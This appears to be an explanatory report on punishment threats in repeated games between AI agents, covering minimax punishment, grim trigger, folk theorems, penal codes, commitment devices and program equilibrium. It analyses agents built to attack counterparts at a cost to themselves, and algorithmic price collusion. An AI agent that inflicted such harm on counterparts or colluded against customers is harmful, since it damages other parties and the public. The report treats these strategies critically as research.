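# Punishment and commitment in multi-agent learning: when agents threaten to minimise a counterpart's payoff

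## What punishment does when two agents keep meeting

In game theory, punishment is behaviour that lowers another party's payoff in response to something that party did. It matters for cooperation because an agent can usually gain in the short term by cheating. If cheating has no later consequences, self-interested agents will not keep cooperating. Two agents that expect to meet again can create those consequences themselves. Each cooperates for as long as the other does, and each lets the other know that cheating will lower the cheater's future payoff. The harshest such threat is to push that payoff as low as possible and keep it there.

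Economists developed most of this theory with firms and states in mind, but it is now also relevant to software agents that act for different people. Suppose two delivery companies share a charging depot and each leaves its bookings to an AI agent. Each company is its agent's *principal*, the person or organisation the agent acts for. An agent's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it may observe, and its *payoff* is a number that measures how well its principal does. Each agent can keep to the agreed hours, take the other's hours as well, or jam the booking system so that hardly any van gets charged.

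### A game with three moves

The following game is a minimal version of that situation. Both agents choose at the same time among Cooperate (C), Defect (D) and Attack (A). In each cell, the first number is the row agent's payoff and the second is the column agent's.

| | C | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | −2, −1 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| **A** | −1, −2 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

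The four cells at the top left are the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which two parties do better if both cooperate but each is tempted to defect. The payoffs come from the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. The code of the first is lost, but *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds the second from the surviving code of the strategies entered in it. If the other agent cooperates, an agent gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other defects, it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Both agents therefore defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

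Mutual defection is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In a single round of this game it is the only equilibrium, with or without Attack. An agent that will never meet its counterpart again has no reason to attack, because defecting always gives it a higher payoff: 5 rather than −1 if the counterpart cooperates, 1 rather than −1 if it defects, and −2 rather than −3 if it attacks.

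Attack does change how badly one agent can hurt the other. An agent's *minimax value* is the lowest payoff to which a punisher can hold it when it responds as well as it can. The target can get at most 5 against C, 1 against D and −2 against A, so its minimax value is −2, and A is the move that enforces it. In some games a punisher does better by randomising. *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Manea, 2016), gives the example of matching pennies, where the value is 1 if the punisher must pick a fixed move and 0 if it may mix. Mixing would not help here, because any chance of C or D would let the target get more than −2.

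Without Attack, the minimax value rises to 1, the payoff from mutual defection. So in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst an agent can do to its counterpart is stop cooperating. Attack, the third move, lets an agent do harm beyond withdrawing cooperation. Compared with mutual defection, attacking a defector lowers the target's payoff by 3 and the attacker's by 2.

### What changes when the game repeats

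A *repeated game* is the same interaction played again and again by the same agents, who can react to what happened before. To compare a gain now with losses later, the theory uses a *discount factor* (δ), a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a payoff in the next round counts against the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 counts as 2.7 if it arrives one round later and 2.43 if it arrives two rounds later, and an endless run of 3s adds up to 30. It is usual to multiply the total by 1 − δ, which turns the 30 back into 3 and puts the repeated game on the same scale as a single round:

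average payoff = (1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …), where uₜ is the payoff in round t.

The discount factor δ can also represent the chance that there will be another round. The rules of Axelrod's second tournament gave each move a 0.346% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997.

Whether the game has a fixed last round matters a great deal. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed last round as the classic case in which repetition fails to sustain cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

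When there is no known last round, an agent can make its future behaviour depend on what its counterpart does today. *Defection* in the wider sense means departing from the expected cooperative behaviour for one's own gain, and the move D is the simplest case. Two policies for responding to defection are very common. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the counterpart first defects, then punishes for ever. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the counterpart's last move, so it stops punishing as soon as the counterpart cooperates again.

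Suppose both agents have been cooperating and one considers defecting. Defecting would earn it 5 in that round instead of 3, a gain of 2. If its counterpart then plays D forever, the defector can get at most 1 in each later round, a loss of 2 per round. If the counterpart plays A forever, the defector can get at most −2, a loss of 5 per round. Either threat deters a sufficiently patient agent from defecting, but the threat of A also deters less patient agents.

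Fudenberg and Maskin state the general result, known as the folk theorem. If the players discount the future little enough, any outcome that gives every player more than its minimax value is the average outcome of some Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In the proof, everyone plays their part in the outcome until somebody deviates, and the others then hold the deviator to its minimax value forever. That loss outweighs any short-term gain from deviating.

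The theorem should concern designers because it requires only that no agent gain by changing its policy alone. It doesn't ensure that carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's interest after a deviation, and Fudenberg and Maskin point out that it may not be. In the example game, a punisher that attacks forever gets −1 a round to keep its counterpart at −2, when it could get a higher payoff by defecting.

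Another problem is that the same threat can sustain both fair cooperation and exploitation. If the row agent always defects and the column agent always cooperates, they receive 5 and 0 a round. With only C and D available, this could not last, because the column agent can secure 1 a round by defecting. Once the row agent can threaten to attack, the column agent can guarantee itself only −2, so it will accept 0 if it is patient. Lowering the minimax value widens the range of outcomes, good and bad, that threats can enforce, so someone has to decide separately which outcomes they should enforce.

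### The 2020 framework

That decision is built into the framework behind this report's question. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jesse Clifton set out a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing catastrophic conflict involving advanced AI. He was concerned with failures of cooperation between very capable AI systems, or between people who rely on them, and he expected such systems to differ from human negotiators in their ability to make binding commitments, modify themselves and model one another.

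The agenda treats many of these failures as social dilemmas, which it defines by conditions on the payoffs. Mutual cooperation must give a higher payoff than mutual defection, cooperating alone, or a coin flip over who exploits whom. Agents must also have a motive to defect, which can be greed (the extra payoff from defecting on a cooperator), fear (what an agent saves by defecting when the other defects), or both. The C and D moves of the example game meet these conditions, with greed of 2 and fear of 1.

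In Example 5.1.1, Clifton sketches how two learning agents might escape such a dilemma. At each step, each agent receives an observation, acts on it according to its policy and collects a reward. V₁(π₁, π₂) is the total value agent 1 can expect if the agents run policies π₁ and π₂, and V₂(π₁, π₂) is the total value agent 2 can expect. Before deployment, the agents or their overseers can simulate the outcomes of different pairs of policies, and they bargain over which pair to use.

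They first agree on a *welfare function* w, a rule that scores outcomes for both parties together. This could be the sum of the two payoffs, or one of several functions that measure each side's gain over the *disagreement point*, the payoffs the parties get if they fail to agree. Clifton suggests estimating that point either as the value each agent can guarantee itself against the worst its counterpart might do, which is again −2 in the example game, or as what the agents would earn if each learned on its own.

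The *cooperative policies* are then the pair that maximises the agreed function:

(π₁ᶜ, π₂ᶜ) = arg max w(π₁, π₂), taken over all pairs of policies.

If the welfare function w is the sum of payoffs, the example game gives 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 when one side defects on a cooperator, 2 for mutual defection and less than zero for any outcome involving an attack. The cooperative policy is therefore to play C every time. It is rarely this easy to identify in real tasks, and two principals may want different welfare functions.

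Next, each agent needs a *switching rule*, a test for whether its counterpart has defected. Formally, this is a function of everything the agent has observed so far that outputs 1 for "switch to punishment" or 0 for "stay". Clifton gives three examples, modelled on earlier work with trained agents. An agent that can see its counterpart's actions can switch as soon as one departs from the cooperative policy. An agent that sees only its own rewards can switch when their average falls more than a set margin below the level expected from mutual cooperation. In the third example, the agent uses a trained model to estimate the probability that its counterpart is cooperating, and switches when the estimate drops too low.

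The last part is the *punishment policy*, the behaviour an agent adopts after it detects a defection. Clifton gives the extreme case as a formula. For agent 1 it is

π₁ (minimax punishment) = arg min over π₁ of [ max over π₂ of V₂(π₁, π₂) ].

The bracket in the formula is the highest payoff agent 2 can get against a given policy of agent 1. Agent 1 then picks the policy that makes this payoff as small as possible. Agent 1's own payoff is not in the formula, so there is no limit on how much of it agent 1 may give up to hurt agent 2. In the example game, the policy agent 1 picks is to attack in every round.

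Clifton describes this as the general form of grim trigger and notes that two agents running it are in a Nash equilibrium if each can see the other's observations and actions, so that no defection goes unnoticed. The folk theorem also requires the agents to care enough about the future, a condition his sketch doesn't state. His framework assumes that there are only two agents and that neither has private information about, say, its own goals. He lists relaxing both assumptions as open research, along with how cooperation decays as the agents see less of each other's actions.

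### How dangerous, and on what evidence

After giving the formula for grim trigger, Clifton immediately warns that it is "intuitively an extremely dangerous strategy for promoting cooperation". In the example game, two agents built to the specification above each earn 3 a round as long as neither makes a mistake. But if one misreads a single C as a D, it starts attacking, the other agent's switching rule registers the attack as a defection, and both get −3 a round from then on, which is below even the minimax value.

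Clifton also writes that grim trigger does poorly in empirical studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but its results in two tournaments were middling. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of strategies*, the documentation of an open-source library for running such tournaments, lists grim trigger as seventh of fifteen entries in Axelrod's first tournament, which tit-for-tat won. In a 2012 tournament with nineteen strategies, grim trigger came tenth by average score.

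Tit-for-tat, the usual alternative, is both more successful and less robust than its fame suggests. When Knight and colleagues ran Axelrod's second tournament 25,000 times with the original entries, tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. When they gave each move a 1% chance of flipping by accident, it fell behind several rivals. In a field of 272 strategies, it did not make the top sixteen, and machine-trained strategies took most of the leading places.

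These tournaments also had no Attack move. Players could punish only by defecting, so the results bear on how *long* an agent should punish but not on how *hard*. *When Punishment Pays*, a paper on how punishment evolves, cites an experiment closer to the second question. In that experiment, which used repeated games, players who did not punish ended up with higher payoffs than players who did. Punishing took the place of cooperating in the same round, as Attack does in the example game. The paper gives the finding little weight, arguing that pairs can already reach full cooperation through tit-for-tat and that adding costly punishment can only lower payoffs. It even holds that the issue of punishment does not arise in pairs.

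That conclusion is too hasty here because it assumes that the prospect of losing the other side's cooperation is enough to deter. Whether it is depends on how large the temptation to defect is and how patient the agents are. A comparison of earnings also mainly captures threats that failed, since a threat that works perfectly is never carried out and so lowers nobody's earnings. The experiment still gives reason to expect losses once punishment starts.

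Someone who designs agents that punish defection must decide how severe the threat should be, how to make it credible, what evidence should trigger it and when it should end. The principals must first agree on what their agents should cooperate on, and they might ask whether a single shared agent could serve them both. They will also want a way to check that the trained agents actually deter defection.

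## How severe the threat has to be

An agent that wants to deter defection has reason to threaten the worst it can do. If the threat works, the agent never has to carry it out, so in theory a severe threat lowers its payoff no more than a mild one. The agent may also not know how tempted or how patient its counterpart is, and the harshest threat deters the widest range of counterparts. A result by the economist Dilip Abreu, cited by Fudenberg and Maskin, also supports severe threats. If credible threats can sustain an outcome, agents can sustain it by threatening each deviator with the equilibrium that is worst for that deviator.

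How severe the threat has to be depends on how much the counterpart gains by cheating now and how much it loses later.

### The deterrence condition

Let c be the counterpart's payoff per round from mutual cooperation, d its payoff from the most profitable single defection, and p the most it can get per round while the punishment lasts. Suppose the punishment starts in the round after the defection and never ends. Defecting then gains the counterpart d − c at once and loses it c − p in every later round. Discounted to the present, those losses add up to

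(c − p) × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = (c − p) × δ / (1 − δ).

Defection doesn't pay as long as the gain is no larger than the loss:

d − c ≤ (c − p) × δ / (1 − δ), which rearranges to δ ≥ (d − c) / (d − p).

In the example game, c is 3 and d is 5. If the punisher plays D forever, p is 1 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/4, or 1/2. If the punisher plays A forever, p is −2 and the condition becomes δ ≥ 2/7, or about 0.29. The harsher threat also deters agents with a δ between 2/7 and 1/2, who would cheat if the only threat were permanent defection. If δ is the chance of another round, the interaction must last at least two rounds on average for the threat of defection to work, but only about 1.4 for the threat of attack.

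The change at the threshold can be abrupt. In Fudenberg and Maskin's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is also 1/2. Below it, the only equilibrium of the repeated game is defection in every round. At 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including full cooperation.

Punishment doesn't have to last forever. If it stops after k rounds and both agents go back to cooperating, the defector loses (c − p) × (δ + … + δᵏ). The table gives the lowest δ at which each punishment deters defection in the example game.

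| Length of punishment | Punisher plays D | Punisher plays A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 round | never deters | 0.40 |
| 2 rounds | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 3 rounds | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| forever | 0.50 | 0.29 |

One round of attack deters more agents than permanent defection does. Continuing the attack after the second or third round adds very little deterrence, because the agents who are hardest to deter barely care about later rounds. A designer can therefore get nearly all of an attack's deterrent effect without grim trigger's permanent punishment.

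For agents that weigh all rounds equally, *Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) gives the sufficient number of punishment rounds as (d − c) / (c − p), rounded up. In the example game, one round is sufficient with either punishment, although a defector punished with D exactly breaks even. As c gets closer to p, the number of rounds grows without bound, and if cooperation gives an agent no more than its minimax value, no length of punishment is enough. The paper mentions rock-paper-scissors as such a game.

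### Two versions of the folk theorem

The folk theorem extends this reasoning to every achievable agreement that leaves each agent above its minimax value. To put it in symbols, let V be the set of average payoffs that the agents can reach by some mixture of the game's outcomes, and let mᵢ be agent i's minimax value. Then:

for every v in V with vᵢ > mᵢ for each agent i, there is a number δ* < 1 such that for every δ > δ* the repeated game has an equilibrium in which each agent's average payoff is vᵢ.

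The order of the statement matters: the required patience δ* depends on the agreement, and some agreements need much more of it than others.

Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971) proves an earlier, more limited version, whose floor is the payoff each agent gets in a Nash equilibrium of the single round. The agents keep to the agreement until somebody deviates, then play the one-round equilibrium forever. Patient agents don't deviate from the agreement, by the same inequality as above. They don't deviate from the punishment either, because each is already making its best move against the others' moves and can't change what they do later. The agents would therefore be willing to carry out their threats, which makes this a *subgame perfect equilibrium*. Fudenberg and Maskin note that Friedman was explicitly concerned only with Nash equilibria, although his result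 also has this stronger property.

Fudenberg and Maskin's contribution was to show that agents can threaten to hold each other to the minimax value and still be willing to carry out the threat. Punishing forever doesn't work in general, because a punisher may prefer to stop. In their proof for two players, any deviation triggers a fixed number of rounds in which both agents minimax each other, after which they return to the agreement. If either deviates during the punishment, the count starts again. The punishment has to be long enough to deter cheating, but short enough that an agent would rather finish it and return to the agreement than deviate and restart it. They show that if the agents are patient enough, some length meets both requirements.

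The proof fails for three or more players, because there may be no combination of moves in which every player minimaxes every other player at once. Fudenberg and Maskin then need an extra condition, which in effect requires that the players' payoffs can vary independently. The group can then reward the punishers without also rewarding the player they punished.

In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the two versions of the folk theorem cover the same agreements, because mutual defection is both the one-round equilibrium and the worst that either side can impose, as Manea points out in his slides. If Attack is added as a third action, Friedman's version covers only agreements that give each agent more than 1 a round, while Fudenberg and Maskin's covers all those that give each more than −2.

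Their economic example of the difference is two firms that choose how much to produce. In a Stackelberg outcome, one firm leads and produces a lot, and the other earns less profit than it would if they chose on equal terms. A harsher punishment can hold the second firm to this outcome, but Friedman's can't, because it returns the firms to equal terms, where the second firm earns more.

### What else the threat can enforce

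Mutual cooperation, which gives each agent 3, was already above Friedman's floor. The Stackelberg case is typical of the agreements that the lower floor adds. When agents are very patient, every agreement that only the attack can enforce leaves at least one of them no better off than if nobody had cooperated.

One such agreement is the exploitation described earlier, which gives the row agent 5 a round and the column agent 0. If the column agent refuses, it gets 1 in that round and at most −2 in each later round. It will comply if its δ is at least 1/3.

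The threat can also enforce an arrangement that benefits neither agent. Suppose both agents alternate between a round of mutual defection, at 1 each, and a round of mutual attack, at −3 each, and anyone who skips an attack round faces attacks forever. Both average around −1. But an agent that skips its turn to attack gets −2 in that round and at most −2 in every later round, so again it will comply if its δ is at least 1/3. At the charging depot, the two agents would jam the booking system every other day, each only because the other would jam it every day if it stopped. Two agents with a δ of 0.4 could not sustain cooperation by threatening to defect, but threats of attack could trap them in either of these arrangements.

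Jessica Taylor's *Hell Is Game Theory Folk Theorems* (2023) takes the point to its extreme. Her dialogue imagines 100 prisoners, each with a dial that runs from 30 to 100. The temperature in degrees Celsius is the average of the dials, and everybody wants it as low as possible. Yet everybody sets the dial to 99, because if anyone goes lower, all of them choose 100 in the next round. A prisoner who turns the dial down to 30 cools the room by 0.69 degrees for one round and heats it by a full degree in the next, so it isn't worth doing. The folk theorem allows this arrangement because 99 degrees is better than the 99.3 degrees a prisoner would suffer by choosing 30 while all the others chose 100.

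In Taylor's dialogue, which assumes infinitely patient players, one character correctly concludes that a costly punishment option makes more bad equilibria possible without adding good ones, since mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is already an equilibrium without it. But agents with discount factors between 2/7 and 1/2 can sustain cooperation only if the attack is available.

Many commenters on the dialogue thought the example absurd. Some asked why anyone would punish a person who was helping them. Others observed that the equilibrium is brittle, because if just two prisoners turn their dials down together, they get 98.6 degrees even with everyone else punishing them, and others would soon join. One commenter added that the real trouble in game theory comes from players who can benefit at one another's expense, which nobody in this example can.

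These objections are strong against wasteful agreements but much weaker against exploitative ones. The two agents that jam the booking system would both gain by stopping together, so they have good reason to do so if they can communicate. But the row agent that collects 5 a round would lose from any renegotiation, and with only two agents, the column agent has no one else to rebel with. A designer who gives an agent a severe threat should therefore worry more about unfair agreements than about wasteful ones.

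Cooperation can also harm outsiders. In *Learning to Charge More*, Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) study firms whose software sets prices. They prove that grim trigger can keep prices above the competitive level in a subgame perfect equilibrium if the firms satisfy a standard discounting condition. The firms are cooperating in exactly the sense used here, and their customers pay higher prices as a result.

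### Computing the harshest punishment

With two agents, the harshest punishment is easy to compute. The punisher ignores its own payoffs and treats the interaction as a *zero-sum game*, in which whatever the target loses the punisher wins. Let x(a) be the probability with which the punisher plays move a, and u(a, b) the target's payoff when it answers with move b. The punisher then has to

minimise z, subject to Σₐ x(a) × u(a, b) ≤ z for every move b, with the probabilities x(a) adding up to 1.

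This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. In the example game, the constraint for the target's move D is 5x(C) + x(D) − 2x(A) ≤ z. The smallest possible z is −2, which the punisher reaches by putting all probability on A.

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, turned the folk theorem into an algorithm for finding Nash equilibria in two-player repeated games where players care about their average payoff. Its running time grows polynomially with the size of the game, rather than exponentially. The strategies it finds can be described compactly and need only finitely many internal states, so a simple program can run them.

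Their method takes the game as a table of moves and payoffs, but most tasks for software agents don't fit in a table. Munoz de Cote and Littman (2008), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extended it to games with changing states, such as two players who walk across a grid towards their goals and may block each other's way. The algorithm first solves two zero-sum games, one with each player as the target. The solutions give each player an attack strategy, a defensive strategy and a guaranteed payoff. The algorithm then searches the achievable payoffs for the pair that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their guaranteed payoffs. If both players can gain, it returns a plan that achieves those payoffs, with the attack strategies attached as threats. Otherwise it returns the defensive strategies for both players.

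In the example game, the result would be mutual cooperation, backed by the threat of permanent or repeated attack, and each agent would gain 5 over its guaranteed −2. In a less symmetric game, the threats would also affect the terms of the agreement. The algorithm measures each agent's gain from the payoff it would get under attack, so an agent that can do more damage gets a better deal.

Both algorithms need to know the rules and payoffs in advance. When agents have to learn them, designers can train a punishment policy by rewarding it with the negative of the counterpart's reward. In the version Jacq and colleagues use, each agent estimates the highest payoff that another player could still get if everyone else tried to hold it down. The agent keeps such an estimate for every situation and combination of moves, and corrects it after every move. This method requires agents to observe one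 another's rewards, as Jacq and colleagues assume they can. Two companies that keep their finances private could not do this, and an agent that misjudges what its counterpart values may put a lot of effort into a punishment that doesn't hurt.

The punishing policy also has to be trained against a target that keeps adapting. A policy trained against only one fixed opponent learns to hurt that opponent, and a different one may find a way around the punishment. The target's true payoff under punishment, p, is then higher than it appeared in training, and the threat deters less than its designer thinks.

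With three or more players, the minimax value is much harder to compute. *The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that even approximating it closely is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses a game based on one of those problems, which is to colour the n nodes of a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. Two punishers each name a node and a colour, and the target tries to guess a node that one of them has named. The target wins if it guesses correctly or if the punishers' colours clash. If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can follow it and hold the target to a 1/n chance of winning. If none exists, they must sometimes clash, and the target can do slightly better. The punishers would therefore have to solve the colouring problem to find out how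 severely they can punish the target.

Finding an equilibrium is still hard without minimax punishments. Borgs and colleagues also show that finding any equilibrium of a three-player repeated game is as hard as finding one in a two-player game played once, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast general solution. They add a third player to the two-player game, who picks one of the other two, proposes a different move, and collects any extra payoff the move would have earned that player. The original two can avoid losing to the third player only by playing an equilibrium of their own game in every round. Every player's minimax value in this construction is zero, so knowing the harshest punishments doesn't help to find an equilibrium.

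Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the proof but dispute what follows from it. They argue that if efficient computation matters because real players have limited computing power, then potential cheats are limited too. They also let players remember earlier rounds and use public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open channel. When one player deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other an encrypted random number, which they use to generate joint random moves that the target can't predict. Because the punishers can coordinate, they can again solve a linear program, and an approximate equilibrium can be found in polynomial time. They can sometimes also push the target's payoff lower than they could by randomising separately, a possibility that Fudenberg and Maskin had noted and set aside.

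With two agents, the severe minimax punishment can be computed with a linear program, while Friedman's milder one requires an equilibrium of the single round, which is hard to compute in general. A designer may therefore end up with a minimax threat because it was easier to specify, without having decided that the situation called for it.

### How much severity is worth having

The deterrence condition can also be solved for p, which gives the mildest permanent punishment that still works:

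p ≤ c − (d − c) × (1 − δ) / δ.

With δ = 0.9, the right-hand side is about 2.78 in the example game, so a threat to lower the defector's payoff from 3 to 2.78 a round is enough to deter defection. With the δ of about 0.997 in Axelrod's second tournament, a threat to lower it to 2.99 is enough. At that δ, the attack's payoff of −2 is nearly five points lower than necessary. The extra severity doesn't benefit either agent while both cooperate, since each gets 3 a round whatever the threat, and it leaves both worse off whenever an agent punishes by mistake.

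*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) describes an agent that responds to a defection by returning to ordinary selfish play for just long enough that the counterpart loses more than it gained. The agent does not try to do harm for its own sake. It multiplies the counterpart's gain by a factor above 1 when setting the length of the punishment, which leaves some margin for error.

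In some situations that margin should be large, because the temptation may vary from round to round. With δ = 0.9, permanent defection deters an agent from taking a one-off prize of up to 21, and permanent attack deters it from taking one of up to 48. If the depot's agents might one day be able to lock the other company out during its busiest week, a threat that is adequate on ordinary days could fail then.

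Missed defections are another reason. If the punisher notices a defection only with probability q, the expected loss shrinks in proportion, and the condition becomes

d − c ≤ q × (c − p) × δ / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 again, permanent defection deters only if the punisher catches at least one defection in nine, while permanent attack still deters if it catches one in 22. In the formula, a harsher threat can therefore make up for poor monitoring. But the formula assumes that the punisher never sees a defection that didn't happen, and an agent that misses most defections is likely to make that mistake too. Where there is a choice, it is safer to improve detection than to make the threat harsher.

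## Making the threat believable

A threat deters only if the counterpart expects the punisher to carry it out. The counterpart has reason to doubt a threat of permanent attack, because attacking gives the punisher −1 a round, while playing D against a defector would give it 1. A counterpart that knows these payoffs may defect anyway and wait for the punisher to stop.

*Subgame perfection* is the formal test of whether a threat is believable. A subgame is what remains of a game after a given history of moves. A set of policies is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those reached only after a deviation. Grim trigger with A fails the test because the punisher would gain by dropping the attack after a defection. Grim trigger with D passes because it is an instance of Friedman's punishment.

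Tit-for-tat fails too, as Conitzer and Oesterheld point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (2023). Suppose one of two tit-for-tat agents defects once. If the other retaliates, they take turns defecting from then on, and the retaliator averages 5/(1 + δ) a round, where δ is the discount factor. If it ignores the defection, both cooperate and it gets 3 a round. Ignoring the defection is therefore better when δ is above 2/3.

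A designer can make a threat believable by choosing a punishment that the agent will have reason to carry out, or by binding the agent to carry it out even if doing so is later against its interests.

### Punishments worth carrying out

Punishing agents that fail to punish can fail to make a threat believable when agents discount the future, as an example from Fudenberg and Maskin shows. The punisher gets −2 a round while it holds its target to 0, so it needs the threat of a longer punishment to go through with it. Whoever administers that second punishment needs the threat of a longer one still. If agents weigh all rounds equally, the punishments can keep getting longer. If they discount the future, distant rounds count for so little that the extra length soon adds almost nothing, and the next threat is too weak to make an agent carry out its punishment.

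Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that agents don't need such a chain. His *simple penal codes* for n players consist of n + 1 paths, each a fixed sequence of moves for everybody. The players start on the path they want to sustain, and each of the other n paths punishes a different player. Whenever a player deviates alone, everybody switches to the start of that player's punishment path, whether the player cheated on the agreement, refused to punish someone else or refused to take part in its own punishment. Among policies that don't randomise, these codes can sustain any behaviour that a subgame perfect equilibrium can.

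Checking single deviations is enough to tell whether a penal code is subgame perfect. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) models collusion between learning agents as an implicit penal code and restates the condition. At every step of every path, a player must gain no more by deviating than it loses by moving to the start of its own punishment path.

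The mutual punishment in Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player proof is a code of this kind. In the example game, its shortest version is one round of mutual attack before the agents go back to cooperating. An agent that cheats gets 5 instead of 3, then −3 instead of 3 in the next round. Cheating doesn't pay if

2 ≤ 6δ, or δ ≥ 1/3.

In the punishment round, an agent that skips its attack gets −2 instead of −3. But the punishment then starts again, so it gets −3 instead of 3 in the next round. Both agents take part if

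1 ≤ 6δ, or δ ≥ 1/6.

The code therefore works for any δ of at least 1/3. When δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, it sustains cooperation where the threat of permanent defection can't. A single round of attack that the defector endures without joining in requires a δ of at least 0.40. The code can deter less patient agents because the defector joins in the attack on itself and gets −3, below its minimax value of −2. It has reason to join in because that is the only way back to cooperation.

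Lengthening this punishment makes it less credible. With two rounds of mutual attack, the agents take part only if δ is at least 0.41, and with three rounds only if it is at least 0.55. By then permanent defection is the better threat. No agent would take part in permanent mutual attack, since it could get −2 a round by refusing.

The one-round code also recovers from mistakes. If the row agent misreads a C as a D, it attacks in the next round while the column agent cooperates. Each then treats the other as having deviated, so both attack in the following round, as the code requires, and then return to cooperation. One misreading leads to two bad rounds, whereas under grim trigger every later round would be bad.

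A punishment path can reward the punisher. If the row agent cheats, the code might require it to play C for one round while the column agent plays D. The column agent then gets 5 for punishing, so its threat is believable. The row agent gets 0 instead of 3, which is a smaller loss than in a mutual attack, so this code deters only agents with a δ of at least 2/3. For patient agents it is the better choice because it avoids the mutual attack.

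In all these cases the agents must see each other's moves and agree on which path they are on. Two companies that buy their agents from different developers can't assume that both agents follow the same code, so they would have to settle on one beforehand.

Uncertainty about the punisher can also make a threat believable. Fudenberg and Maskin study repeated games with a known last round in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", for instance by punishing even when that lowers its own payoff. An ordinary player then has a reason to punish too, because backing down would reveal that it is ordinary. In two-player games that last long enough, even a tiny chance of craziness can sustain any outcome that gives both players more than their minimax values. The outcome depends on the kind of craziness, so the theory is little help in predicting play. But it may suit software better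 than people, since a developer could release a few agents that punish regardless of their own payoff among many that don't.

### Binding an agent in advance

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and benefit the player who makes it. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) quotes his requirement that the player "must commit himself to a conditional choice". The condition is essential in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the row agent's best reply is D whether the column agent commits unconditionally to C or to D. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) likewise states that no one-sided, unconditional commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game.

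Software is already committed in one sense, because a program written to attack after a defection will do so unless someone changes it, however much the attack lowers its principal's payoff. The counterpart may still doubt whether the program is what its principal says it is, and whether the principal will rewrite it once attacking lowers that payoff too far.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) sets out a general theory of *commitment devices*, meaning anything that binds a player in advance to act in a stated way. In one example, a divorcing couple play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse may hire a flexible lawyer or a tough one. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everybody else, including a spouse without a lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives. If both spouses hire one, they cooperate, even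 though they play only once.

Conditional commitments can easily contradict each other. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Their solution is to let each commitment device respond to the other device rather than to the action it selects. Under this rule, a newspaper would print a shop's advertisement only if the advertisement gave a definite price for every advertisement the other shop might place.

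Kalai and colleagues prove that, with devices of this kind, the players of any two-person game can reach every achievable outcome that gives each at least its minimax value. This is essentially the same range of outcomes as in the folk theorem for repeated games, but it requires neither repetition nor patience. Either player may decline to use a device. They acknowledge that the devices are mathematical constructs, which may have no natural counterpart in practice.

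### Programs that read each other

For software, a natural counterpart is source code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a program, each program reads the other's code, and the programs then choose the moves. For the example game, the following program would do:

```
read the other program's code
if it is identical to this program's code:
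    play C
otherwise:
    play A
```

If both principals submit this program, they get 3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program attacks and the deviator gets at most −2. Both submitting this program is therefore an equilibrium, even in a single round. The threat is believable because the code is visible and will run as written.

The attack isn't needed to sustain cooperation here. In a repeated game, a cheat collects 5 before the punishment starts, and the punishment has to outweigh that gain. A program that reads the other's code can respond before the first move, so a cheat never gets the 5. If the program's last line were "play D", a deviator would get at most 1, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. The attack matters only for arrangements that give one of the agents less than 1.

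Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for such programs, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls his equilibria "very brittle". Two slightly different versions of the matching program do not count as a match, so each responds to the other as it would to any opponent. With A in the last line, an extra space in one file would give both sides −3. Conitzer and Oesterheld give the example of two charitable funds run by AI. Their programs could never match, even if both funds wanted to cooperate, because each contains code specific to its own causes.

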